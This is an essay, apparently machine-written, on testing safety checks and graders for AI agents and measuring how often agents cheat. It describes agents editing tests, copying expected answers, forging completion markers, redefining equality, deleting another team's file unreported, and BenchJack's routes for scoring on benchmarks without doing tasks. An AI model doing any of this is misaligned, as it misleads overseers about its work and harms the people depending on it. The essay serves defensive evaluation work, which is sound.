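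Some rules cannot fail on any log. Dokhanchi and colleagues asked people who knew formal logic to formalize the requirement that at some time in the first 30 seconds, a car's speed goes over 100 and stays there for 20 seconds. One of them wrote, in effect, "at some time in the first 30 seconds, *if* the speed is over 100, it stays there for 20 seconds". Every car satisfies this version. A car whose speed is 100 or less at any moment in that period, such as a parked car, satisfies it because the "if" condition is false at that moment. A car that stays over 100 for the whole period satisfies it too. *A Framework for Inherent Vacuity* shows that the rules satisfied vacuously in every system are the ones that can be simplified without changing their meaning. Whoever writes a check can look for this fault before any agent runs.

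### How well model judges do

A model judge is the usual choice for requirements that no fixed rule covers. Gabor and colleagues compared judges with two simpler methods of catching coding agents that cheat. For each of 154 hard programming problems, they put the tests in a folder that the agent could read and edit, so it could copy the expected answers into its code or change the tests. They held back up to 30% of each problem's test cases without telling the agents, and had people review every submission that any method flagged.

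The judges read the problem and the agent's final code. Of 308 submissions from two agents, OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code, 12 were cheats. On problems with clear and correct tests, GPT-5 raised one false alarm and missed no known case, and GPT-4.1 made no errors. Only a handful of the 12 cheats came from these problems, too few to rank the better judges. Across all problems, GPT-5 wrongly flagged 1% of honest submissions and missed 2 of the 12 cheats. Both misses involved a problem with a wrong test case. The judge had not seen the tests, so code written to match the wrong answer may have looked like an honest mistake.

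Hidden tests added little. Across three agents, one of them Google's Gemini CLI, 14 submissions passed the visible tests but failed a hidden one. Seven of these were cheating, three used shortcuts that did not solve the problem in general, and four were honest attempts that were too slow or missed an unusual case. Three other shortcut solutions, all by Claude Code, passed every test, including the hidden ones.

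Watching the test files for changes was even less useful. It flagged six Gemini runs, and the submitted code was correct in all six. In five, the agent had deleted a test file after passing the tests, apparently to tidy up, and in the sixth it had edited the test program to remove a time limit. The method caught none of the agents that copied answers into their code, because they hadn't changed the test files.

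People did not review every submission that all the methods had cleared, so some cheats may have gone undetected. Competition problems are also easier for a judge to assess because the whole solution fits in one file. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, used more complex tasks. Gabor and colleagues report that METR's judge missed the same share of cheats, 16.7%, but wrongly flagged 4.6% of honest runs.

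A judge that reads only a record of the work also cannot find out what the record leaves out. *SCOUT* (Chen, Yu and colleagues, 2026), which assesses agents that operate a computer through its screen, gives the judge access to the computer after the agent has finished. First, a model with no tools reads the task, the opening screenshot and the list of the agent's actions, and writes a rubric describing what safe completion of the task would involve. It does not see the agent's reasoning, which may contain false claims about safety. A second stage then uses the rubric to investigate. It can run commands, open files, operate the screen and retrieve earlier screenshots in case evidence has since disappeared.

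In one task, an agent changed the permissions on some files. The screenshots did not show which ones. SCOUT inspected the disk and found that every user of the machine could now read hidden password databases, which were outside the task.

Chen and colleagues scored the judges with F1, which combines the share of flagged runs that were unsafe with the share of unsafe runs that were flagged. A perfect score is 100. The second benchmark, OS-Blind, uses plain accuracy.

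| Judge | Unsafe F1, AutoElicit-Bench | Accuracy, OS-Blind |
|---|---|---|
| SCOUT | 75.4 | 76.4% |
| Best judge without tools, shown every screenshot | 69.1 | 70.0% |
| Best judge with tools but no separate rubric stage | 41.7 | 52.8% |

Tools alone therefore did not help. The judges in the last row were built to verify that a task was complete, and they investigated without first working out what could have gone wrong. When Chen and colleagues had SCOUT write its rubric and investigate in a single step, its F1 fell from 75.4 to 53.1, and it used 204 tokens (word fragments) to reason about the rubric instead of 1,642. With a much smaller model as the judge, F1 fell from 54.5 to 12.5. These results are a good reason for both models and people to write down the possible harm before looking at the evidence.

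The judge that received every screenshot also used about 2.8 times as many tokens as SCOUT. However, the judges with tools each assessed fresh runs of the agent, so they did not all see the same behaviour. The F1 scores also rely on safety labels from the benchmark's own automatic evaluator. OS-Blind provides little evidence about false alarms because nobody can complete its tasks safely. SCOUT was weaker on system sabotage, where it tended to rely on visible outcomes and pay too little attention to the agent's intent.

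Inspecting a run after it ends can't undo an action such as sending an email, but the findings can help with another attempt. When Chen and colleagues reset the computer and let the agent retry with SCOUT's objections in its instructions, the share of unsafe runs fell from 30.2% to 17.2%. It was 19.8% with a preliminary version of SCOUT that judged each action before it happened and blocked the ones it judged unsafe. This preliminary version is closer to what operators of live systems could use, because they can rarely reset a real computer.

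### Requiring both a judge and a rule

An operator who has both a fixed rule and a judge must decide how to combine them. Bhardwaj and colleagues argue for accepting work only if both accept it. Their argument needs no assumption about how good the judge is:

1. A false accept is a defective piece of work that gets through.
2. If both checks must pass, any defective work that gets through must have passed the fixed rule.
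3. So every false accept of the combination was already a false accept of the rule alone. Adding the judge can remove some but cannot create any.
4. In the same way, sound work that the rule rejects stays rejected, and the judge may reject more. False rejects can only rise or stay the same.

When an action must pass both checks, someone who tricks the judge, for example by hiding instructions to it in a document, still has to get past the rule. If passing *either* check were enough, tricking the judge would be a way around the rule, so Bhardwaj and colleagues' software does not allow checks to be combined that way.

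They did not measure a judge, so the cost needs an illustration. Suppose an agent produces 100 defective and 900 sound pieces of work. A fixed rule accepts 20 of the defective ones and rejects 9 of the sound ones. The judge has the error rates that METR found, so it accepts about 17 defective pieces and rejects about 41 sound ones. If the two make their mistakes independently, the results are:

| Work is accepted if | Defective work accepted, of 100 | Sound work rejected, of 900 |
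|---|---|---|
| the rule passes it | 20 | 9 |
| the judge passes it | 17 | 41 |
| both pass it | 3 | 50 |
| either passes it | 34 | 0 |

Requiring work to pass both the rule and the judge stops 17 more defective pieces but rejects 41 more sound ones. That is worthwhile if a defect means lost patient records, but not if it means a badly formatted report. The two checks' mistakes may not be independent, though. If the judge misses the same defects as the rule, the combination could still accept 17 defective pieces, stopping only three more while rejecting almost all of the 41 extra sound ones. A judge is therefore most useful when it uses different evidence from the rule.

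The argument also depends on both arrangements checking the same work, but an agent that can retry changes the work. Suppose its first attempt is sound, and the rule passes it but the judge wrongly rejects it. The agent then revises the work and introduces a fault that neither check detects, so the combination accepts the faulty version. The rule alone would have accepted the sound version. An operator who allows retries should therefore keep the rejected versions and check what the agent changed, especially when only the judge rejected them.

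### Can't agents fool these checks too?

Checks that catch known defects can still miss new ones. Bhardwaj and colleagues repaired their checks until they rejected all 171 defective files, which were empty or contained only blanks or filler. They then tried 60 files that had structure but no content, such as a document with headings and nothing beneath them. The repaired checks accepted 14 of them.

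An agent has to do more of the real task to fool a check on effects than to fool a check on wording. It can pass a search for the word "backup" by writing the word, which leaves the files as vulnerable as before. To pass a comparison of checksums, it has to put an unchanged copy of every file outside the folder. It could still put the copies on a disk that the company wipes every night, but it would have done most of the work of a real backup, and the company can prevent this by naming the permitted disks.

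Semantic checks are hard to predict when a model is the judge, but the others are mostly predictable. A program that compares checksums or tests who owns a ticket gives the same answer every time, just as a word match does. A model judge's answers depend on which model is used. SCOUT's F1 ranged from 54.5 to 75.4 when three different models judged the same agent, so switching to a cheaper judge model in effect changes the check.

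Unpredictability also hurts honest agents, which cannot learn from a rejection if the same work might pass tomorrow. It makes sense to use fixed rules that return a clear error wherever possible, and the judge only for the rest. Where a wrong rejection would do serious harm, work the judge objects to can go to a person instead of being blocked.

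## How to test the check itself

Whoever did the work usually complains when a check wrongly rejects it. If the check wrongly accepts the work, the log shows the same pass as for sound work, so nobody has a reason to look again. A check that has never rejected anything may have been run only on good work, or it may be unable to reject anything.

Even specialists write checks that pass trivially. *Four Ways to Forge a Bundle My Own Verifier Calls Clean* (Hill, 2026) quotes a report from IBM's hardware designers that about 20% of their formal rules typically turned out to be trivially true when first run. Hill also tested his own program, which verifies the evidence behind claims about AI agents and had 112 statements that could reject a submission. He disabled these statements one at a time and reran all his tests, and in 75 cases no test failed. After he repaired four known flaws and added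 tests for them, disabling the original statements still made a test fail in only 37 cases. He then wrote tests for the refusals themselves. By that point the program had 119 such statements, and a test failed for 112 of them. This is one person's measurement of one program, but anyone can repeat the method on their own check.

### Two error rates

A check can make two kinds of mistake, and each has its own rate:

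false-accept rate = defective cases accepted ÷ all defective cases

false-reject rate = sound cases rejected ÷ all sound cases

In the notation of probability, these are α = P(accept | defective) and β = P(reject | sound).

A false-accept rate does not show whether a check refuses too much, because refusing too much can only lower it. *Auditing the Hand-Written Inputs of Learned Access Control* (Jalil Sarghaleh and Hazrati, 2026) measures this kind of error in rules that make a program refuse certain requests outright. One author and three language models each derived such rules from the text of five public access policies. If one section of a policy says that only nurses may add a note, the obvious rule refuses everyone else, but another section may allow doctors to add notes too. Among rules that faithfully copied an explicit restriction, 16 of the author's 23 and 63 of the models' 109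 refused something the policy allowed. In use, the four sets of rules would have blocked between 16% and 78% of everything the policies permit.

Twelve of the rules had the opposite fault and covered no possible request. Such a rule has a false-reject rate of zero because it never applies. Jalil Sarghaleh and Hazrati therefore test each rule both for wrong refusals and for whether it covers any possible request.

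False rejects may be harder than false accepts for a check's author to foresee. Before Bhardwaj and colleagues built their fault-planting method, they had found six defects in their checks by hand. The checks' documentation mentioned three of the four false accepts but neither of the two false rejects. Six cases are too few to estimate a rate, but the pattern has a plausible explanation. Authors know some of what they chose not to catch, but they usually never thought of the legitimate inputs that their check refuses.

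### Planting faults without consulting the check

Bhardwaj and colleagues measured both rates by planting faults in finished work. The method has four steps:

1. Start with sound work that the check accepts.
2. Choose an edit and record whether the result will be defective or still sound. Emptying a file makes it defective, for example, while adding a blank line to a text normally leaves it sound.
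3. Make the edit without consulting the check.
4. Run the check and count its mistakes.

A tester has to label whether a planted change makes a difference before making the edit, because afterwards the tester may be tempted to excuse the check. Some planted changes make no difference, and testers normally leave those out of the false-accept rate. But if a tester leaves out every change the check missed, the rate will always be zero, however bad the check is.

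To enforce the third step, the authors wrote a test that reads the code of their fault-planting programs. It fails if that code imports a check, reads a check's source, treats a task differently because of its name, or runs another program. This blocks the ordinary ways knowledge of the check could influence the faults, but the authors acknowledge that it can't stop people from remembering what they wrote.

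Mechanical edits also can't break a requirement about how two files relate, such as that every module has a test, because they change one file at a time. To cover these and other subtle cases, five AI agents that had not seen the checks wrote 38 faults. These faults exposed four defects in the check for module tests.

One agent changed an invoice quantity from 50 to 50.0 and labelled the result defective. The check correctly accepted the invoice, because the two quantities are equal. Trusting the label would have led the researchers to change a correct check so that it rejected sound invoices.

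### Why the author's own faults prove little

People who plant faults to test their own check tend to choose the faults they had in mind when they wrote it. If the check catches them all, that shows the author was consistent, but it is weak evidence that the check would catch faults the author did not foresee.

Xu and Tao (2026), in *Discriminating Fixture Coverage in Agent-Infrastructure Verification Suites*, tested eleven checks on software that assembles a chat window from messages arriving through several channels. The checks passed a correct version and failed a version with every known fault, which is the usual evidence that checks work. But when they removed only the code that discards duplicate messages, all eleven checks still passed, because other parts of the program made the duplicates in the test inputs harmless.

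Xu and Tao added a twelfth check and then froze the set. An outside reader, who knew the titles of the checks but had not seen the test inputs, specified ten new faults, and the checks caught five. The reader was trying to defeat the checks, so this result doesn't estimate how many ordinary faults they would catch.

Three of the five missed faults did not change the program's behavior on any test input, so stricter assertions would not have caught them. For example, one made the program ignore capitalization in session names, but no test used two names that differed only in capitalization. The other two faults corrupted internal records that no check examined. Five new inputs, with the old assertions, caught all five faults. But Xu and Tao chose those inputs after studying the faults, so the result does not show how well the checks would catch other faults.

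Testing a check on obvious faults can also make it look more reliable than it is. *Self-Supervised Scaling of Terminal Environments for Scientific Domains* (2026) describes a check that rejected conspicuous errors in a first audit. The researchers thought this result might overstate the check's reliability, so they built harder cases, including harmless changes that the check should accept. Judged against labels fixed in advance, the check was wrong in 9 of 1,200 cases.

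### From no false accepts to 23.3%

Bhardwaj and colleagues found 47 defects in checks that had passed review and shipped. They call all 47 vacuous, but their breakdown includes three kinds of defect. In 34, a check accepted defective work, and 14 of those had survived a first repair. In two, a check rejected sound work. In the other 11, a check reported that it could not judge work it should have rejected.

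The last group also distorted the measurement. At one stage, 84 of the 233 mechanically edited cases came back as "unable to judge" and dropped out of the calculation. The false-accept rate looked perfect partly because the difficult cases were no longer counted.

After the repairs, the checks accepted none of 209 defective cases and rejected none of 62 sound ones. That does not make the true rates zero. When a check makes no mistakes in *n* cases, a standard upper limit (the end of a 95% Wilson interval) is

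3.84 ÷ (*n* + 3.84)

This gives 1.8% for false accepts and 5.8% for false rejects.

The authors then froze the checks and tested them on the files described earlier, which kept their structure but had no content. The checks accepted 14 of 60 (23.3%, 95% interval 14.4% to 35.4%) and rejected none of 35 sound cases. The first count was 21 of 67, but the authors reread those 21 and decided that seven were not defective. For instance, one task required tests to contain no fixed delays, and emptying the tests had removed the delays.

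The paper describes rereading only the files that the checks accepted. If any of the 46 rejected files were also mislabelled, they are still counted in the total, which makes the rate slightly too low.

Both measurements used the same checks on different faults. The checks had been repaired until they caught every fault in the first set, so the zero showed that the repairs worked on those faults. The upper limit of 1.8% accounts for chance in sampling faults of that kind, but doesn't cover other kinds. The 23.3% figure doesn't predict the rate in real use, because nobody knows how often agents submit files with headings and no content.

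Three of the 14 false accepts show that a flaw fixed in one check can remain in similar ones. The check for operating instructions could earlier be passed by a file with all its headings and no text beneath them. That check was fixed, but three similar checks, including one for privacy policies, still had the same flaw. The first set of test faults could not expose it, because emptying a file also removes the headings.

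The researchers tested their own system. They wrote the tasks, the checks and the fault-planting programs, and the lead author founded Qualixar, the company that develops the software. They released the code so that others can repeat the measurements. The 23.3% is easier to believe than the zero because it is an unflattering result that they went looking for. All these rates describe their own checks, and other people's checks could be much better or worse.

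Retries make a given rate more serious. If each defective attempt has probability α of passing and an agent may try *m* times, the chance that at least one gets through is

1 − (1 − α)^*m*

The chance that the check accepts at least one defective attempt is about 17% over ten attempts if the false-accept rate α is 1.8%, and 55% over three attempts if α is 23.3%. The formula assumes that the attempts are independent and all defective. A real agent can learn from each rejection and may then do the work properly or find a gap in the check. An operator who reports a false-accept rate should therefore also report how many attempts the agent gets.

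### How a citation checker passed an invented case

The checker that accepted the invented *Smith v. Jones* searched only for citations to reporters on its own list, which did not include F.3d. It used the same list to decide which citations were valid, so it could never reject a citation for naming an unlisted reporter. Invented citations are also more likely than real ones to name an unlisted reporter, so the checker was more likely to miss the citations it was meant to catch.

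According to its documentation, the checker would flag any citation that was not a real case, so someone who read only the documentation would have seen no problem. Testing could also miss the fault. A tester who invented cases using only the reporter abbreviations on the checker's own list would never have tried F.3d, because it was not on the list.

A better version would first search for anything shaped like a citation, such as a number, an abbreviation and another number, and then confirm that it had looked up every one. It would also need a rule for reporters missing from its list. F.3d is the third series of the *Federal Reporter*, which publishes decisions of the US federal appeals courts, so a checker that rejected every citation to an unlisted reporter would reject many genuine ones. Bhardwaj and colleagues treat their reference lists as incomplete and reject only what a list contradicts,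 but that rule alone would let the invented case through again. The checker could instead look up unlisted citations in a full legal database or send them to a person.

### Repairs, and the sound work they can reject

Requiring the work to exist and have content fixes a vacuous check, but it can also reject correct work that has nothing for a rule to apply to. *Evidence-First Agentic Verification* (2026) gives the example of a rule that negative numbers must appear in parentheses. Its verifier counts the rule as met if a financial report contains no negative numbers. A check that required at least one would reject a company's accounts for having no losses. The check should therefore require the report the user asked for, but not every item a formatting rule might cover.

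When the right amount is known, the check can set a minimum. The repaired ledger check does this by requiring every original transaction to remain. But if the task were to remove a duplicate transaction, the same requirement would reject the correct repair. So the minimum has to come from the request, and somebody has to update it when the request changes.

The repair for a self-attested check is to take the value from a source the agent cannot write to. *Latent Failure, Distant Repair* (2026) builds test tasks for agents that operate computers. Of its 135 final checks, 76 referred only to values calculated during the run, so an agent could pass with mutually consistent but wrong results. The researchers tied the checks to reference values instead. A reference value can cause false rejects if it is out of date or records only one of several correct answers.

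Sometimes the software already has a value that doesn't come from the check. Bhardwaj and colleagues' software recorded which check had judged each attempt, but it got the name from the check itself, which could have supplied a false one. They changed the software to record the name it had used to select the check.

The testing software can also cause false rejects. In *Who Verifies the Builder?* (2026), language models tested software that other agents had built. Between 0.7% and 2.3% of their tests were wrong, mostly because the tests required behaviour that the specification left open. The program that ran the tests was a larger source of error. It marked every test designed to run on several inputs as failed, and the researchers noticed only when a building agent rejected the results. Operators can find such faults by letting agents dispute rejections and having a person settle the disputes.

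### BenchJack's audit of ten benchmarks

A benchmark for agents is also a check, because a program decides whether the agent has completed each task. In May 2026, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?*, presented BenchJack, a system that directs a coding agent to look for ways of scoring on a benchmark without doing its tasks. BenchJack then confirms what it finds by running the benchmark. It listed 219 flaws in ten popular benchmarks, and on nine of them it achieved near-perfect scores without solving a single task. The flaws were of eight types:

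- The agent and the program that evaluates it share an environment.
- The agent can reach the correct answers.
- The evaluator runs material from the agent as code.
- A model judge can mistake the agent's text for instructions.
- The evaluator matches text too loosely.
- The scoring logic has gaps, so an agent can earn credit without meeting the real requirement.
- The evaluator trusts output that the agent could have altered.
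- The agent has permissions that the task does not need.

Several of these flaws also occur in safety checks. Loose text matching is a weakness of lexical checks, and an evaluator that trusts output the agent could have altered is relying on self-attestation. Counting flaws is a poor way to judge how bad a benchmark is, because most flaws affected either a single task or every task, and one flaw that affects every task is enough to make the scores meaningless.

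Wang and colleagues had a coding agent repair the benchmarks, after which the original method of cheating almost always failed. But when BenchJack audited the repaired versions from scratch, the share of tasks it could cheat on had fallen by more than half in only four of the ten benchmarks. In many of the others, the agent and the evaluator ran together, and no small patch could separate them.

The researchers repaired and re-audited the four better-designed benchmarks three times. The share of tasks that BenchJack could cheat on fell from near 100% to below 10%. BenchJack found no remaining way to cheat on WebArena, which tests agents on websites, or on OSWorld, which tests them on a desktop computer. The coding tool Claude Code did both the auditing and the repairs, so a different auditor might still find ways to cheat.

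The paper also offers a checklist of 30 questions. One of its easiest tests is to run every task with an agent that does nothing. If that agent scores above zero on any task, the scoring is faulty.

### A test plan for one check

This plan needs one check, a way to run it on stored examples and a second person who has not read its code.

1. Write down the harm that the check should prevent, and save a copy of the check. Don't change it until you have recorded the results.
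2. Submit nothing. Try a missing file, an empty one and one that contains only blanks. The check should reject all three unless an empty result would be correct.
3. Collect sound cases, including unusual ones. For a check on backups, these might be a folder with a single file, a very large folder and file names in another alphabet.
4. Give the second person the statement of harm and some of the sound cases, but not the check. Ask for defective versions of several kinds, such as the right structure without content, one item missing out of many, an old version, or the right action on the wrong object. Each version should contain one fault, with a label written before the edit.
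5. Run the check on everything. Record whether it accepted, rejected or could not judge each case, and the reason it gave. Keep the cases it could not judge in the totals, and treat a rejection for the wrong reason as a miss.
6. Calculate both error rates and their upper limits. With no mistakes in 20 cases, the true rate could still be as high as 16%. Getting the limit down to 5% takes 73 cases without a mistake.
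7. Reread the labels of all the cases, not just the surprising ones, and compare them with the statement of harm.
8. Repair the check, and look for the same fault in any similar checks. Then ask someone else for a new kind of fault, and report the result of that run before making further repairs.

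## How to measure how often it happens

A check's false-accept rate measures the share of defective work it lets through, but not how often agents submit such work. Measuring that requires going through agents' runs and counting the cases. No published study appears to have done this across several models for vacuous compliance with safety checks specifically. Existing figures cover similar behaviours, some much more similar than others.

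Studies of skipped safety steps are only loosely related to vacuous compliance. *Beyond Goodhart's Law* compares models under four kinds of pressure (authority, urgency, appeals to empathy and obfuscation) and scores whether they followed required procedures. This scoring catches an agent that skips a procedure, but may miss one that performs it without serving its purpose. The rules that Song and colleagues used have the same gap, since they accept a verification of the wrong person. *Safe Actions Alone Do Not Ensure Safe Agents* (2026) tests how well other models spot safety steps that agents left out, not how often agents leave them out. The field studies of agent-written tests don't record whether anyone had required a test.

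*One Analyst Is Not Ground Truth* (2026) comes closer to measuring the rate. It graded financial spreadsheets that agents had built and looked for signs that the agents had recalculated them before finishing. Claude Sonnet 5 did so in every task it completed, yet its work failed the balance-sheet test in 40% of them. All of this work would have satisfied a rule that required recalculation. But in one case the agent's own check reported a gap, and it tried to track down one of the errors and ran out of budget. An agent that does this is trying to do the job, so the 40% is not a rate of vacuous compliance either.

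### Which runs to count

Even with perfect labels, the rate depends on which runs are counted in the denominator. Suppose a company reviews 1,000 runs from each of two agents. In 200 of each agent's runs, the task calls for a deletion, and a check blocks any deletion the user has not confirmed. Agent A passes the check in 160 of those runs, but in 24 of the 160 its question told the user nothing useful. Agent B often tries to delete without asking and is blocked, so it passes in only 60 runs. In 18 of those, its question told the user nothing useful.

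| Denominator | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| All runs | 24 of 1,000 (2.4%) | 18 of 1,000 (1.8%) |
| Runs in which the check applied | 24 of 200 (12%) | 18 of 200 (9%) |
| Runs in which the check passed | 24 of 160 (15%) | 18 of 60 (30%) |

The share of all runs helps the company estimate how many cases to expect in a month. The share of runs in which the check applied is better for comparing agents, because it leaves out runs in which they had no check to satisfy. The share of passes shows how far the company can trust a pass. Agent B looks better on the first two measures only because it fails the check outright so often, and a larger share of its passes are vacuous. Anyone who publishes a rate should give all four counts, so that readers can work out the other rates.

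The second denominator can mislead if the agent influences it. An agent that archives old files instead of deleting them never triggers a check on deletions, so its runs drop out of the count. For a fair comparison, the tester has to choose the tasks in advance and include only those in which a competent agent would have to trigger the check.

*How Do Agent Harnesses Create Value?* (2026) reports 229 runs on retail tasks, of which 137 ended with the wrong result. A verifier rejected 83 of these, along with 16 of the 92 correct runs. In 48 of the wrong runs, the agent claimed success and the verifier did not object. That is 21% of all runs, 35% of the wrong ones, or 37% of the 130 that the verifier did not reject. The 48 include honest mistakes, so these figures measure false passes in general, not just vacuous compliance.

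Some collections of incidents can't be used to calculate a rate per run, because nobody knows how many runs the incidents came from. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* gathers 3,607 incidents that users reported in public, and labels 87 of them (2.4%) as "metric spoofing". That percentage is a share of complaints, and vacuous compliance is especially unlikely to produce a complaint because the user sees a check that passed.

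### The Reward Hacking Benchmark

Thaman's benchmark, in which an agent submitted an empty model file, is probably the large comparison between models that comes closest to measuring vacuous compliance. Thaman designed it so that an honest solution always exists, which is also a condition for vacuous compliance. But most of its shortcuts exploit a grader rather than a safety check, and the harm is a wrong or unearned result.

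The tasks come in four families: building a data pipeline, investigating service logs, speeding up a program, and reconstructing a dataset from scattered files. Each family has six steps. An agent gets the steps either separately or in a chain of up to seven, where later steps need the output of earlier ones. The instructions do not mention monitoring. In the standard setup, the grading scripts are in the agent's workspace and files with useful hints are next to the inputs. Thaman argues that this is common practice in public benchmarks.

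Each run gets two scores. A grader that the agent cannot access recomputes the correct result, and a separate program applies fixed rules to the log to detect exploits. A run can therefore be correct and still contain an exploit. The table shows the share of runs with an exploit, first on the standard tasks and then on harder versions.

| Model | Standard tasks | Hard tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.0% | 1.8% |
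| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.0% | 1.2% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet v2 | 0.6% | 3.4% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.6% | 3.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.8% | 3.6% |
| GPT-4o | 0.9% | 4.1% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 3.9% | 8.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.6% | 9.7% |
| o1 | 6.8% | 12.4% |
| o3-mini | 7.1% | 13.8% |
| o4-mini | 8.4% | 15.2% |
| o3 | 11.8% | 19.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | 13.9% | 22.3% |

All of these models date from 2024 or 2025, so the table is a poor guide to current ones. It does show that a model's success rate is a weak predictor of how often it uses exploits. Claude Opus 4.5 and o3 completed almost the same share of standard tasks (88.5% and 87.9%), but o3 used an exploit in about one run in eight.

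DeepSeek's V3 and R1-Zero share an architecture and the data from their first stage of training. Developers then trained V3 mainly on example answers and R1-Zero by reinforcement learning. R1-Zero's rate was higher in every task family, by 11.7 to 15.1 percentage points. This is strong evidence that something in the later training affects the rate, but the models differ in that whole stage, so the comparison does not show that reinforcement learning alone caused the gap.

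The hard tasks have more data, more decoys and tighter limits than the standard tasks, but the same shortcuts. A successful honest solution took a median of 23 tool calls on the hard tasks and 12 on the standard ones. All thirteen rates rose on the hard tasks. The rise for the two Claude 4.5 models is small enough to be chance, so the evidence is the pattern across models. Rates also jumped in five-step chains, where the fifth step is the first that the grader checks against hidden data, so the agent can no longer confirm its own result.

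Thaman then *hardened* the environment by removing the hint files, randomising details of intermediate files, recomputing each step, and moving the grader out of reach behind stricter format rules. Exploits fell from 6.5% to 0.8% of runs, while task success barely changed (83.2% to 82.8%). Protecting the grader had the largest effect of any single change, lowering the exploit rate to 3.8%. The starting rate of 6.5% is higher than the 4.6% average of the thirteen standard rates, so it presumably covers a different mix of tasks.

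Two of the benchmark's six categories are close to vacuous compliance. "Sequence manipulation" covers forged steps, such as a fake completion marker or an invented intermediate file, and made up 31% of exploits. "Proxy gaming" includes minimal output that passes a format check but leaves out the content. The paper's text doesn't give a share for proxy gaming, but leaked answers made up 24% and tampering 19%, which leaves about 26% for proxy gaming and the other two categories combined.

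The run with the empty model file counts as both sequence manipulation and proxy gaming, because the agent forged a training step and its report passed the format check. When a run fits several categories, a fixed ranking determines its main one. Sequence manipulation ranks above proxy gaming, so it is this run's main category. Readers who look only at main categories will therefore underestimate how often agents produce output that merely fits a format.

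Taking 31% of the average standard rate of 4.6% suggests that agents forged steps in roughly 1.4% of runs. This estimate is very approximate, partly because the category also includes steps that agents skipped.

### Tests that no honest solution can pass

*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) removes the need to judge each run by making an honest pass impossible. It takes coding tasks from two established benchmarks and changes the tests to contradict the written description. In one version, a single expected value is wrong, such as 3 where the description implies 2. In the other, an added assertion contradicts an existing one. The agent's instructions are to follow the description, leave the tests alone and stop if a test is faulty, so any pass means the agent cheated.

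The cheating rate depended heavily on the kind of task. When one expected value was changed to a wrong one, GPT-5 cheated on 76% of tasks from SWE-bench, which involve large software projects, and on 2.9% of short programming problems.

Agents passed the tests in four ways. They edited the tests, recognised a test's input and returned the answer that would pass, counted calls so that the same input gave different results, or redefined what "equal" means. In one run, GPT-5 created an error code that counted as equal to any string. The unchanged test passed, but it would have passed with any string in place of the correct code.

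That closely resembles vacuous compliance, but it lacks one element of the definition because the agent had no better way to pass. Its honest option was to fail and report the fault. ImpossibleBench therefore measures how readily agents fake a pass when the alternative is failure, which real agents face whenever a check is broken. Editing the tests is tampering, and the Claude models did this in most of their cheating runs on SWE-bench tasks with contradictory assertions.

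Changes to the set-up moved the rates a great deal. These figures are for tasks with contradictory assertions:

| Change | Model | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict instructions instead of loose ones, short problems | GPT-5 | 92% | 1% |
| Strict instructions instead of loose ones, SWE-bench | GPT-5 | 66% | 54% |
| An option to stop and call for a person, SWE-bench | GPT-5 | 54% | 9% |
| An option to stop and call for a person, SWE-bench | o3 | 49% | 12% |

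The option to stop had much less effect on Claude Opus 4.1. Hiding the tests reduced successful cheating to nearly zero for the models Zhong and colleagues tried it on, but those models also solved fewer of the original tasks. A cheating rate therefore applies to a model with particular instructions and tools, so an operator who uses different instructions has to measure it again.

### The Frontier Hazard Tracker

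The thirteen models in Thaman's benchmark are old, but the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the AI safety company Gray Swan launched in December 2026, covers current ones. For each of 20 models, it reports the share of runs in which the agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and GPT-6.2 Sol in 1.1%. Google's Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0% and Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 18.6%. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports the highest rate, 62.8%, for Gemini 3.8 Flash. Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 each cheated in 4.1% of runs.

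The tracker's broad definition of cheating includes, according to Faisal, tampering with the scorer, reaching a goal in a way that undermines it, and crossing a boundary. In one scenario, an agent had to free up space in a shared store of software files. It deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using, and it never filed a report. The agent achieved the literal goal, but no safety check approved the deletion. An unknown share of each rate comes from such cases, so the tracker measures vacuous compliance less closely than Thaman's two categories do.

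An average over 25 scenarios also does not show how the cheating is distributed. An agent that cheated in a fifth of its runs on one scenario, and never on the others, would score 0.8%, but an operator whose work resembles that scenario should expect cheating in 20% of runs. Gray Swan keeps its test items private so that they do not end up in training data, which makes the scores harder to game but also harder for outsiders to examine. The company pays for the public tests itself and sells private evaluations to AI developers.

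### A contrast with open rule-breaking

The rates in the Aithos Foundation's LARA study are much higher, but they measure how often agents follow instructions that would require them to break European law, which is a different behavior. LARA places agents in simulated businesses and gives them such instructions. For example, a telecom company's agent is told to collect details of customers' lifestyles for advertisers while it handles a routine upgrade. A panel of AI judges decides whether the agent took the prohibited action.

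*Frontier agents don't comply with standards, even when instructed to* (Aithos Foundation, 2026) reports that the models obeyed the law in 31% of runs on average. The figure rose to 44% when their standing instructions also included an order to follow the law, the relevant legal text and examples of breaches. Every model also broke its own maker's usage policy, at rates ranging from 2% of runs (Claude Opus 4.8) to 79% (Grok 4.3). The researchers checked the legal figures with a lawyer, but the policy figures are the judges' unreviewed verdicts.

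As a commenter on the study objected, the operator in these scenarios tells the agent to do something illegal, even when it also tells the agent to obey the law. The results therefore show which of two conflicting instructions agents follow, not that agents break the law unprompted.

The telecom agent breaks the rule openly if it just collects the data. If a check required the customer's consent, the agent could comply vacuously by asking, "Shall I go ahead with your upgrade and update your profile?" and recording the answer as consent. Adding the check might therefore reduce open rule-breaking without protecting any more customers, so an operator should measure the rates of both open rule-breaking and vacuous compliance before and after adding a check.

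### No cases in 40 runs

Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 used no exploits on Thaman's standard tasks, for which each model attempted 40 task instances. The formula for the upper limit when a check makes no mistakes applies here too. With no cases in 40 runs, the upper end of the 95% Wilson interval is

3.84 ÷ (40 + 3.84) = 8.8%

An agent that cheats in 3% of its runs has a 30% chance of not cheating in any of 40 runs. Forty clean runs can rule out a high rate, but they aren't enough to distinguish a rate of 3% from zero.

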